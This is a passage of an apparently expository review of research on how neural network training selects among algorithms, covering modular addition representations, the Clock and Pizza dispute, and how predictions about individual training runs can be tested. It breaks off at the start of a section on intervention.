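# How training selects one algorithm among several: explaining and predicting differences between runs

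## Why the same training task can produce different algorithms

A training task specifies which answers are correct but not how a neural network should arrive at them. Two networks with the same training examples and the same accuracy can therefore reach their answers by different internal steps. Sometimes their training runs differ only in the random numbers they started from. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known case in which small changes to settings and starting weights led networks to learn qualitatively different procedures for the same kind of sum, all perfectly accurate. Researchers would like to explain such differences and, ideally, predict them before training finishes.

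### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, also has attention layers, which compute from the input how much information each position receives from each of the others.

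The loss is a number that measures how wrong the answers are. When the possible answers form a fixed list, researchers usually turn the scores into probabilities and define the loss on one example as minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. With eleven possible answers, spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of about 2.4, and putting 99 percent on the correct answer gives 0.01. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights long after every answer is right.

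Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. At each step it finds, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w (how fast the loss L would rise if that weight alone went up a little) and moves the weight a short way downhill:

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw)

Here η is the step size. The term λw is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient of the loss keeps counteracting the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 2, a weight that doesn't affect the loss shrinks by 0.02 percent per step and loses about 86 percent of its size over ten thousand steps. Most experiments in this field use refinements of the rule, such as AdamW, which rescale the step separately for each weight.

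Before the first step, the training program sets the weights to random values, which is called initialization. The values have to be random because two neurons in the same layer that start with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical slopes at every step and stay identical. If all 500 neurons in a layer started this way, the layer could compute only what a single neuron can. A computer's random numbers come from a deterministic generator, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. A run is one training from start to finish with a given seed and settings. Repeating a run with the same seed gives the same network, apart from rounding errors. Changing the seed changes the initial weights and usually the order of the data, but experimenters can also vary just one of these. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms,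 and Only One Length-Generalizes*, kept the order of the data fixed and varied only the initial weights, so the differences they found between runs must come from the initial weights.

Gradient descent uses only the training examples. Experimenters hold back other examples, called test examples, because a network that has memorized each training answer can score perfectly on the training examples and fail on all others. A network's generalization is how well it does on examples outside its training set.

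Here, an algorithm is the sequence of internal steps a trained network uses to turn its input into its answer, and a circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. Much of the research on circuits rests on a hope called universality, which *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) states as the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If universality fails even on simple tasks, studying one network may reveal little about another.

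### Modular addition and numbers on a circle

Much of the evidence comes from modular addition, a small task that involves adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock, where p = 12, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, because 8 + 6 = 14 and dividing 14 by 12 leaves 2. The full table has only p² entries, which is 3,481 for p = 59, a value that several of the experiments use. A small network can learn the task quickly, so researchers can repeat the training hundreds of times.

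The network receives the numbers as labels, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes between 4 and 6 or that the last number is next to 0. The network learns a list of weights for each number, called its embedding. Yet when researchers plot a trained network's embeddings in a suitable plane, the numbers tend to lie on a circle. A circle suits the task because angles wrap around, as remainders do.

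The numbers can go round the ring in more than one order. As Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, write it, the circle of frequency k places the number t at the point (cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)). The frequency is thus the number of times that the values 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle. For p = 11 the angles, in whole degrees, are these:

| Number t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
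|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0 | 33 | 65 | 98 | 131 | 164 | 196 | 229 | 262 | 295 | 327 |
| k = 3 | 0 | 98 | 196 | 295 | 33 | 131 | 229 | 327 | 65 | 164 | 262 |

At frequency 1, the numbers 0 to 10 are placed around the circle in their usual order. At frequency 3, each number is 98 degrees past the previous one, so counting from 0 to 10 and back to 0 takes three turns, and the order around the circle is 0, 4, 8, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 10, 3, 7. Both arrangements work for addition. For example, 8 + 4 is 1 modulo 11. At frequency 1, the angles for 8 and 4 are 262 and 131 degrees, which add up to 393, or 33 after subtracting a full turn, and 33 degrees is the angle for 1. At frequency 3, the angles are 65 and 33 degrees, and their sum, 98, is again the angle for 1. Frequency 8 gives the same circle as frequency 3 in the opposite direction, as frequencies k and p − k always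 do, so p = 11 has five distinct frequencies.

Magnitude and phase describe the same circles one neuron at a time. In the simplest networks, a neuron has one incoming weight for each of the p numbers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that after training, these weights trace a single wave when plotted against the numbers, with the weight for t equal to α·cos(2πkt/p + φ). The magnitude α is the height of the wave, and the phase φ is its angular shift. With p = 11, k = 3, α = 2 and φ = 0, the weight for 0 is 2, the weight for 4 (its neighbor on the ring) is 1.68, and the weight for 1 is −0.28. Halving α halves all the weights without changing the shape of the pattern. Changing φ to −98 degrees shifts the whole pattern, moving its peak from 0 to 1.

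An untrained neuron's random weights don't form a single wave, but any list of eleven weights can be written exactly as a constant plus five waves, one per frequency, each with its own magnitude and phase. Every neuron therefore starts with a random, measurable amount of every frequency, which is why it may be possible to predict from the initial weights which frequency will come to dominate.

A network usually learns several circles. The networks that Ding and colleagues trained had three to five. When they removed all but one, the network could no longer do the task. The loss stayed high with two circles and came close to zero with three. On a single circle of 59 numbers, neighbors are only six degrees apart, which leaves little margin between the right answer and the one beside it. Adding circles with other frequencies helps because numbers that are close together at one frequency are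 far apart at another.

### Grokking, and four families of explanation

Modular addition is popular partly because of grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described it in small networks trained on small tables of this sort, where accuracy on unseen entries could climb from chance to perfect well after the network had overfitted the training entries. For p = 23, He and colleagues reproduced it with three quarters of the table as training examples and strong weight decay. Training accuracy peaked by about step 1,000, while the test loss was still high. The test loss then dropped steeply, and from around step 10,000 test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*,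 induced it on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on algorithmic data, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in models as simple as linear regression. Grokking concerns when a run generalises, which is a separate question from which of several general solutions it reaches, though the same forces may determine both.

Four families of explanation start from the dynamics of training. The first, symmetry breaking, applies where the task treats several solutions as equal, so that small differences in the starting weights or the data determine which one a run reaches. In competition accounts, the untrained network already contains many faint circuits, which grow at one another's expense until a few remain. Ding and colleagues borrowed this idea, and some of the equations, from ecology. The third family is based on implicit regularization,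 the tendency of the training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. This is called simplicity bias when the solutions it reaches are simple by some stated measure. For example, *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) reports that when initial weights are small, the embeddings of words and symbols reflect simple statistics of the data before those that involve more context. In the last family, which draws on grokking, researchers look for phase transitions, sharp changes in the learned solution either as training proceeds or as somebody varies a setting.

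The families overlap. According to He and colleagues, a competition among waves decides which frequency a neuron learns, and the outcome depends on the initial weights, so their explanation belongs to both of the first two families.

### Symmetric copies and different algorithms

"The two runs learned different solutions" can mean two things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

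If one run on addition modulo 11 learns a circle of frequency 3 and another learns a circle of frequency 5, the two runs have learned symmetric copies of one algorithm. Replacing every number t with the remainder of 5 × t after division by 11, in both the inputs and the answers, turns the first circle into the second. Correct sums stay correct (1 + 2 = 3 becomes 5 + 10 = 4, which is true modulo 11). The new 1, for instance, takes the place of the old 9, because 5 × 9 = 45 leaves a remainder of 1. That place is five elevenths of a turn around the circle, or about 164 degrees, which is where frequency 5 puts the number 1. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues routinely use this kind of relabelling to bring neurons of different frequencies into a common form before comparing them. It helps that 11 is prime, because modulo 12, frequency 3 would put 0, 4 and 8 at the same point and no relabelling could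 separate them.

The equivalence is weaker when a network has several circles, because a single relabelling has to map all of them at once. Modulo 11, a relabelling can turn the pair of frequencies 1 and 2 into 2 and 4, or into 3 and 5, but never into 1 and 3. Networks with the pairs 1 and 2 and 1 and 3 may still go through the same steps with different constants. The symmetry guarantees that any two single frequencies are equally good, but it doesn't guarantee this for these two pairs.

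Zhong and colleagues distinguished two procedures, Clock and Pizza, that both begin with numbers on a circle. Clock multiplies the two circular representations to add their angles, while Pizza averages them and takes absolute values. As a result, the score Pizza gives the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs lie on the circle, while the score from Clock does not. Renaming the numbers changes which inputs are far apart but does not remove this dependence. Gatmiry and colleagues trained sorting networks that all had two attention layers. Some runs came to rely on both layers, while in others the experimenters could remove the second without any loss of accuracy. Relabelling the numbers to be sorted would not make the second layer necessary in those runs.

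Researchers disagree about whether trained networks really divide into those that run Clock and those that run Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues accept that Clock is possible in theory but argue that it does not arise naturally, because they found that the networks thought to run it have nearly the same internal geometry as the Pizza networks. If they are right, this famous example of training producing two algorithms involves only one. The distinction between copies and different algorithms would still hold, since it concerns the procedures themselves, regardless of how often trained networks use each one.

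This distinction matters for explanation because the two sorts of variation have different possible causes. Suppose a network is trained on the whole table for p = 11, with initial weights drawn in the same way for every number. Nothing in the set-up then favours frequency 3 over frequency 5. Both allow the same loss with weights of the same size, and they are equally simple by any measure that ignores the labels. Even if training favours small weights, that doesn't help predict which of the two a run will learn. The outcome depends only on the particulars of the run, chiefly its initial weights, but also the choice of held-back examples if there are any. Without using those particulars, a guess at the strongest frequency in a given neuron will be right one time in five.

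No such symmetry makes Clock and Pizza equally likely. One may fit the architecture better, need smaller weights, or form earlier in training. Zhong and colleagues varied how much their networks could use attention, and found a sharp boundary between runs that their measures classed as Pizza and runs that they classed as Clock. The boundary moved when they changed the width of the network. Someone who knew only these settings could therefore have predicted the algorithm well without looking at the initial weights. An account of how one frequency comes to dominate a neuron can be right every time without predicting whether the network will multiply its circles, as in Clock, or average them, as in Pizza.

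The seed can still matter in both cases. Sorting networks trained under identical settings reached both outcomes, so the initial weights must have determined which one each network reached, though the two were not equally likely. A prediction for these networks has to account for both how strongly the settings favor one outcome and how the particular initial weights affect the result.

### Equal scores and different behavior

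Which algorithm a network learns can affect its answers as well as its internals, because two algorithms often agree only on the inputs that were common in training. Gatmiry and colleagues trained most of their sorting networks on lists of sixteen numbers. Some of the networks used both attention layers and others relied on one, and both types reached perfect accuracy. On longer lists, the networks that used both layers still sorted almost perfectly, but the others did not. The networks that relied on one layer could not sort a run of consecutive integers even when the list was short. Randomly drawn short lists rarely contain numbers that close together, so the training scores did not reveal this weakness. Longer lists exposed it because their numbers lie closer together.

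Averages over seeds can hide this too. If half the runs handle long inputs and half fail on them, the mean accuracy of 50 percent describes none of the networks. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that averaging over seeds is a decision, usually unstated, to treat whatever is particular to a seed as noise. They cite evidence that near the threshold where an ability appears, runs fall into clusters that differ in how they generalize and in their internal mechanisms. They also note that researchers now routinely forecast a large model's loss from smaller models, but not its other properties. A forecast of the loss cannot distinguish two sorting networks that both have a loss near zero.

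There is also no reliable rule for which solution is preferable. When Gatmiry and colleagues switched the task from sorting a list to finding its smallest number, the pattern reversed, and the networks that used only one attention layer handled long inputs better.

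## How to tell which algorithm a trained network uses

To check a prediction about which algorithm a run will learn, researchers need a way to tell which one it did learn. Accuracy can't distinguish the algorithms when every network gets every sum right. The evidence must come from the sizes of the scores the network gives to possible answers, from its activations (the values its neurons take on a given input), or from the effects of altering part of the network. Researchers have tried all of these on Clock and Pizza and still disagree about what they found.

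### Clock and Pizza, step by step

Both algorithms begin with the inputs a and b on a circle of frequency k. The angle from one number to the next is w = 2πk/p, so a lies at (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb).

Clock multiplies these coordinates and combines the products by two standard formulas of trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

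The result is the point on the circle that belongs to the sum. To score a possible answer c, the network multiplies the coordinates of this point by those of c and adds the two products:

Clock score of c = cos(w(a+b−c))

The right answer scores 1, and every other answer scores lower. The difficult step is multiplying one input by another, which a layer of ReLU neurons does not do naturally. An attention layer can do this because it multiplies values computed from the input by attention weights that also depend on the input.

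Pizza avoids multiplying the inputs. It averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint lies inside the circle, at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front can be negative, in which case the midpoint falls on the opposite side of the center. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the center, and the regions nearest to each such line look like a pair of opposite pizza slices. The network still has to double the angle and get rid of the sign. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t for every t, and ReLU neurons produce absolute values easily (|x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)). Applied to the midpoint, this gives approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b)). The same trick on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching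 sine. The last step is the same as in Clock:

Pizza score of c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

In the earlier example of 8 + 4 modulo 11, the two inputs are 131 degrees apart at frequency 1. The extra factor is the cosine of half that angle, 65.5 degrees, so the right answer scores 0.42 instead of the 1 it would score under Clock. At frequency 3, the inputs are only 33 degrees apart and the right answer scores 0.96.

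Pizza fails completely when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, so every candidate answer scores zero and Pizza cannot distinguish the sums 8 and 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for p = 59, two numbers 29 steps apart at frequency 1 have a factor of 0.027, which slight irregularities in the weights can outweigh. Adding a circle with twice the frequency fixes this because it places nearly opposite numbers close together. With p = 11, for example, 0 and 5 are 164 degrees apart at frequency 1 but 33 degrees apart at frequency 2. Zhong and colleagues found such a second circle for each of the three main circles in their standard Pizza network, though these contributed little to its final answers.

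### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues developed their measures on two one-layer transformers trained with p = 59, both of which learned circles. They held the attention constant in Model A, so that it always weighted the two inputs equally, and used ordinary attention in Model B.

Zhong and colleagues' first measure, gradient symmetricity, relies on Pizza using only the average of its two input embeddings. A small change to the embedding of a moves that average exactly as the same change to the embedding of b would, so it has the same effect on every score. In Clock, the effect of changing the embedding of a depends on b. The measure is the cosine similarity between the slopes of the score of c with respect to the embedding of a and the slopes with respect to the embedding of b, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. The similarity is 1 when the two lists of slopes point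 in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the exact Clock formula it is cos(w(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Model B, at 33.36%, was therefore some way from a pure Clock, while Model A was very close to the value Pizza requires.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer, L(a, b), depends on the difference between the inputs. It is a ratio:

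distance irrelevance = (standard deviation of L among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences) ÷ (standard deviation of L over all pairs)

It is 0 when the difference between the inputs settles the score completely and close to 1 when the difference is irrelevant.

The experimenters also used an operation called circle isolation. They found the principal components of the embeddings, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and kept only two at a time, which left the network with a single circle. Model A then got every sum wrong when the inputs differed by certain amounts, as Pizza's weakness predicts, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. On the isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

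| | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

These measures are better at recognizing Pizza than Clock. In an exact Clock every correct answer scores 1, so both standard deviations are zero and distance irrelevance is undefined. A high value in a real network must come from some other variation in the scores. In Model B the scores varied with the sum a + b, which the formula does not predict, and Zhong and colleagues conjectured that the final step was imperfect. They also trained networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. These also tended to have very high distance irrelevance, though they had no attention layer to do the multiplication.

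The cutoffs also depend on judgment. Zhong and colleagues gave 0 to 0.4 as the typical range of distance irrelevance for Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for Clock, but drew the boundary in their main experiment at 0.6. A run at 0.5 would therefore be Clock by the typical ranges and Pizza by the experiment's boundary. Anyone who tests a prediction with these measures should fix the cutoff before looking at the runs.

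### Most runs fit neither label

Both algorithms require circular representations, but most networks in the main experiment did not have clean ones. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with attention strength drawn at random between none and full, and kept the runs that reached perfect accuracy on held-out examples. Of these, 34.31% had circular representations. The shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% for transformers with two, three and four layers.

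Zhong and colleagues used a strict test for a circle. They took the first four principal components of the embeddings, calculated how much of each component a single wave could account for, and required an average of at least 99.5%. Models A and B both reached about 99.8%. A network at 99% would fail even though its plot might look round, so the remaining two thirds probably include some that narrowly failed. They also include networks whose numbers lie along a line or on a curve that twists through three dimensions. Nobody has worked out how those networks add, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study.

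A forecaster who has only the labels Clock and Pizza will therefore be wrong about most of these runs. If the forecaster counts only the circular runs, the result measures how well a method tells Clock from Pizza among runs already known to be circular. Someone would still have to predict which runs will be circular.

### Do the two algorithms really differ?

Even within the circular third, the two formulas do not separate networks as cleanly as their definitions suggest. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks with constant attention, which should produce Pizza. But in the network they examined most closely, the Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the scores and the Pizza formula for 86%.

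The explanation is again a wave of twice the frequency. Across the 151 networks, about 84% of neurons carried one strong wave and a faint one at double its frequency. The faint wave adds to the score of c an amount proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which helps the right answer most when the inputs are opposite each other and the main wave contributes nothing. When Yip and colleagues looked at only the part of the score that comes from absolute values, the figures reversed, to 99% for Pizza and 85% for Clock. This network follows the steps of Pizza, but its scores resemble those of Clock. Circle isolation would hide the resemblance, since it removes the doubled circle that produces it.

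Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues instead examined the first layer of neurons after attention. They downloaded a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and grouped the neurons by frequency. In both networks, two numbers per pair of inputs captured more than 99% of the variation in what a group of neurons received. When plotted, these numbers fill a disc in both networks, as the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm do, whereas the Clock algorithm would place them all on the rim.

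Their argument for why this happens is short. Suppose each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, with the same phase φ for both. Then

cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

Whatever the phase, the neuron receives a mixture of the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. If the phases for a and b are independent, the neurons' inputs depend on four quantities, and the input pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the torus in networks that receive the embeddings side by side. They therefore merged Clock and Pizza but introduced a new distinction, between networks that use the midpoint and networks that use the torus.

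The result is strong evidence against the view that Clock networks compute the sum before their neurons receive it. The difference that Zhong and colleagues measured still remains. The disc describes what the first layer receives on the actual inputs, gradient symmetricity describes how the scores would respond if the embeddings moved, and distance irrelevance describes the final scores. Two networks can share a disc and still differ in the other two measures, as Models A and B do. A forecaster can try to predict those values whether or not "Clock" is the right name for one end of the scale.

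### One scheme for every network

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same team, proposes a description broad enough to cover both. It compares the networks' computation to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, because the first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

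A prime like 11 has no factors to use this way, but circles of different frequencies allow something similar. For 8 + 4 modulo 11, the neurons of frequency 1 might narrow the answer down to 0, 1 or 2, which are neighbors on their circle. On the circle of frequency 3, the neighbors of 1 are 8 and 5, so the neurons of that frequency narrow it down to 8, 1 or 5. Only 1 is in both sets. In this setting, an exact coset is a set of numbers that share a remainder. McCracken and colleagues call a set of neighbors on a circle an approximate coset, and the whole scheme the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

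The scheme is partly testable. The paper proves that for a modulus n, a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of n is enough to keep the right answer well ahead of the others. In trained networks over a wide range of moduli, prime and composite, a logarithmic curve closely fitted the number of frequencies. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings are an exception, which the paper could not explain, and learn all of the roughly n/2 frequencies.

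But McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme's central theorem holds for any neuron whose response is a wave, so nearly every network described so far would satisfy it. They use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, whereas earlier researchers used it for the circuit of a single frequency, and they allow that Clock and Pizza circuits may carry out the strategy in very different ways. With the word defined this way, they don't contradict Zhong and colleagues, and the conflict is over the later claim about the disc.

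*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looked for what independent runs have in common without assuming any formula. The method searches a layer for the few directions in which activations vary strongly and affect the output. These directions form a core if the network can still perform the task after everything else is deleted, and if deleting them reduces its performance to about chance.

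In one experiment, three transformers with different seeds learned to predict a random sequence that moves between four states with fixed probabilities. Each network had a 64-dimensional internal state and a three-dimensional core. The cores lay at nearly right angles to one another, but their contents correlated at about 0.99 after a suitable change of coordinates. Networks that solve this task can differ in little besides coordinates, because the best prediction depends only on which of the four states came last, and four points span three dimensions once their average is subtracted.

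Networks trained on modular addition have more room to differ. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers with p = 53, and in all three, adding 1 to an input rotated the core. The frequencies of the rotations differed from run to run, and the number of rotations depended on when Schiffman measured it. When weight decay stayed on for 20,000 passes through the data, the cores grew from about 15 to about 50 dimensions, and the number of rotations approached 26, the maximum for p = 53. The cores stayed small if Schiffman turned weight decay off after the networks had generalized. Two runs that differ at one stage of training may therefore look alike at a later one, so a record of the outcome has to include the training step at which it was measured.

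### The same dispute over permutations

Modular addition is the simplest example of a group, a collection of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way of undoing every element. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks learn all such tasks with one general algorithm, which represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, much as Clock adds angles.

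*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the same set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. Almost every neuron examined took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. For example, all the rearrangements that move a given object to a given place form a coset.

In their account, such a neuron tests, for example, whether two rearrangements together carry an object to the fifth place. They do if the first moves the object to the place from which the second moves it to the fifth. The neuron codes the five possible intermediate places as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one rearrangement and as the same numbers with opposite signs for the other, so the two numbers add up to zero exactly when the places agree. The neuron then outputs zero. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron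 with all signs reversed detects those mismatches. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of object and place, identify the combined rearrangement.

McCracken and colleagues treat this as a refutation of the general matrix algorithm and conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets on every group. But *A Toy Model of Universality* and its critics studied the same kind of network, and the mathematics helps explain how they could differ. A function that depends only on where one object goes is simple in terms of cosets and also in the matrix-based version of Fourier analysis that both teams used, so evidence that the weights have this form cannot decide between the two accounts. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) has since added a third, the ρ-set circuit, in which each neuron again draws on a single matrix representation.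 Stander and colleagues, who tested their own account by intervening on the networks, concluded that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation even in a setting this well understood.

### Several explanations can fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) made it clearer how hard it is to tell which algorithm a network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in this network by deleting everything else, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical operations such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit.

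They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. The usual test is to replace an internal value with the value it takes on a different input and check that the output changes as the algorithm requires. They tried only two candidate algorithms, but found 159 ways to match them to parts of the network that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each candidate.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, which suggests that richer tasks allow fewer readings. XOR is an extremely simple task with only four input pairs, whereas modular addition with p = 59 has 3,481 input pairs and 59 scores for each. Closely matching all those scores is therefore a far harder test for a formula than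 reproducing four answers is for a circuit.

Finding one circuit in the first run and another in the second does not show that the runs differ, because an exhaustive search might have found both circuits in both runs. To show a difference, a researcher has to apply the same procedure to each run and show that its results vary more between runs than within one.

Stricter tests can also rule out candidate algorithms. Yip and colleagues required their explanation to yield a guaranteed upper limit on the network's error that they could calculate from the weights without trying every input. For the four frequencies of their main network, the limit on the error in the angle-doubling step was between 48% and 70% of the size of the signal, while the true error was 3% to 5%. The limit is loose, but an explanation that had the mechanism wrong would be unlikely to yield one.

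Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for forecasting the outcome of training. The forecaster needs a procedure that gives the same result each time on the same network, but doesn't need to know whether that result is the only true description.

### How finely to tell algorithms apart

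How much there is to predict depends on the scheme used to classify the networks' algorithms. Under the scheme of McCracken and colleagues, nearly all the networks they trained have the same algorithm, so a forecaster who always names it will almost always be right but will not have explained any difference between runs. The labels of Zhong and colleagues give three outcomes if all non-circular networks count as one, and much of the variation among the circular networks follows the strength of attention and the width of the network.

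Recording which frequencies a network uses gives many more outcomes to distinguish. With p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, so a network that uses four of them could use any of 23,751 sets. Treating sets as the same when relabelling turns one into another leaves 819, because each set has 29 such versions. If we compare individual weights, no two seeds give the same result.

None of these levels is the correct one in general, but some are more useful for a given purpose. The distinction between Clock and Pizza matters mainly to people who want to understand the mechanism. Whether one of Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks needs its second attention layer also matters to anyone who wants to sort longer lists. An experimenter can record the answer as yes or no without naming an algorithm.

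## How to test a prediction about which algorithm a run will learn

After choosing how to classify trained networks, a forecaster has to decide how much to predict. Some predictions are easy to get right but explain little, while others fail unless the explanation behind them identifies the correct cause.

### What an account can predict

The weakest useful prediction is about which algorithms can occur at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. One-layer networks added shorter numbers perfectly but failed the longer sums, however wide they were. An account that derives this failure from the number of layers is correct, but it doesn't explain why some seeds succeed and others fail in deeper networks.

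An account may also predict when a change happens, for instance the step at which grokking occurs.

A more demanding test is to predict the share of seeds that reach each outcome. Zhao and colleagues trained their adding networks from hundreds of seeds. At many sizes, the accuracies on long sums fell into two clusters, one high and one low. As the networks grew, the most common accuracy jumped, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. Someone who trained one network at each size could have seen a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds.

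Training data can also change the share of runs that learn each algorithm. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. They then tested the networks on sentences where the rules give different answers, so that a network following the first rule scores 0% and one following the second scores 100%. They trained 50 seeds on each mix of sentences, and every run that settled ended at one of these two scores. When one kind of sentence dominated the data, the settled runs usually learned the same rule, but with some mixes they split between the two. Other runs kept switching between the rules, so a forecast for this task must also include the possibility that a run never settles.

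Predicting which algorithm a particular run will learn requires its initial weights, and perhaps the order of its data. Predicting what share of runs will learn each algorithm isn't enough. An account that can predict individual runs also predicts the shares, since a forecaster can apply it to thousands of random starting points without training any of them.

The most demanding test is to predict the effect of a deliberate change to the starting weights, such as "if we double the magnitude of frequency 5 in this neuron, it will learn frequency 5 instead of 3". A rule based only on a correlation can correctly predict the outcomes of unmodified runs and still fail this test. Biderman and colleagues similarly rank research on training, from predicting a property to intervening in a run to designing a procedure that produces the property. They warn that a researcher can predict well by fitting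 a curve to past runs without understanding what drives the result.

### The steps of a fair test

The forecaster should write the rule down before the test runs start, specifying what to compute from the initial weights, how to classify the finished networks, at which training step to classify them, and what to do with runs that fit no label. Biderman and colleagues give an example from research on memorization, where researchers predicted that language models would be more likely to memorize text that appeared late in training. The first experiments suggested that the order made no difference, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction. Because the researchers had stated the prediction beforehand, both sets of results counted as tests of it.

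The test runs must use seeds that the researcher did not use to find the rule. Suppose that runs learn one of two algorithms equally often and a researcher has trained ten runs. A yes-or-no property of the initial weights that is unrelated to the outcome has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten results. A network has thousands of weights, so a search through them will find several such properties.

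Whether the outcome is a real property of the run is also worth checking. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks to classify small images, changing only the seed. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best networks exceeded 95%. But when Jordan divided the test images into two halves, the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points, so there was almost no real difference between seeds to predict. Jordan found larger real differences between runs when the test examples were of a different kind from the training examples, as they are in the experiments on long sums and question formation.

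The next step is to compare the rule with the base rate, the share of runs with the same settings that reach the outcome. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the data were questions, most runs scored near zero on a multiple-choice test because they failed to answer in the right format. At 10% the runs split into two clusters, and above 20% they all scored about as well as guessing or better. The data mixture alone would therefore predict many of the outcomes if the runs were pooled, so a rule based on the initial weights has to improve on the base rate within each mixture. The 10% mixture leaves the most variation for such a rule to explain.

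Then comes intervention. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* shows why correlations are not enough here.

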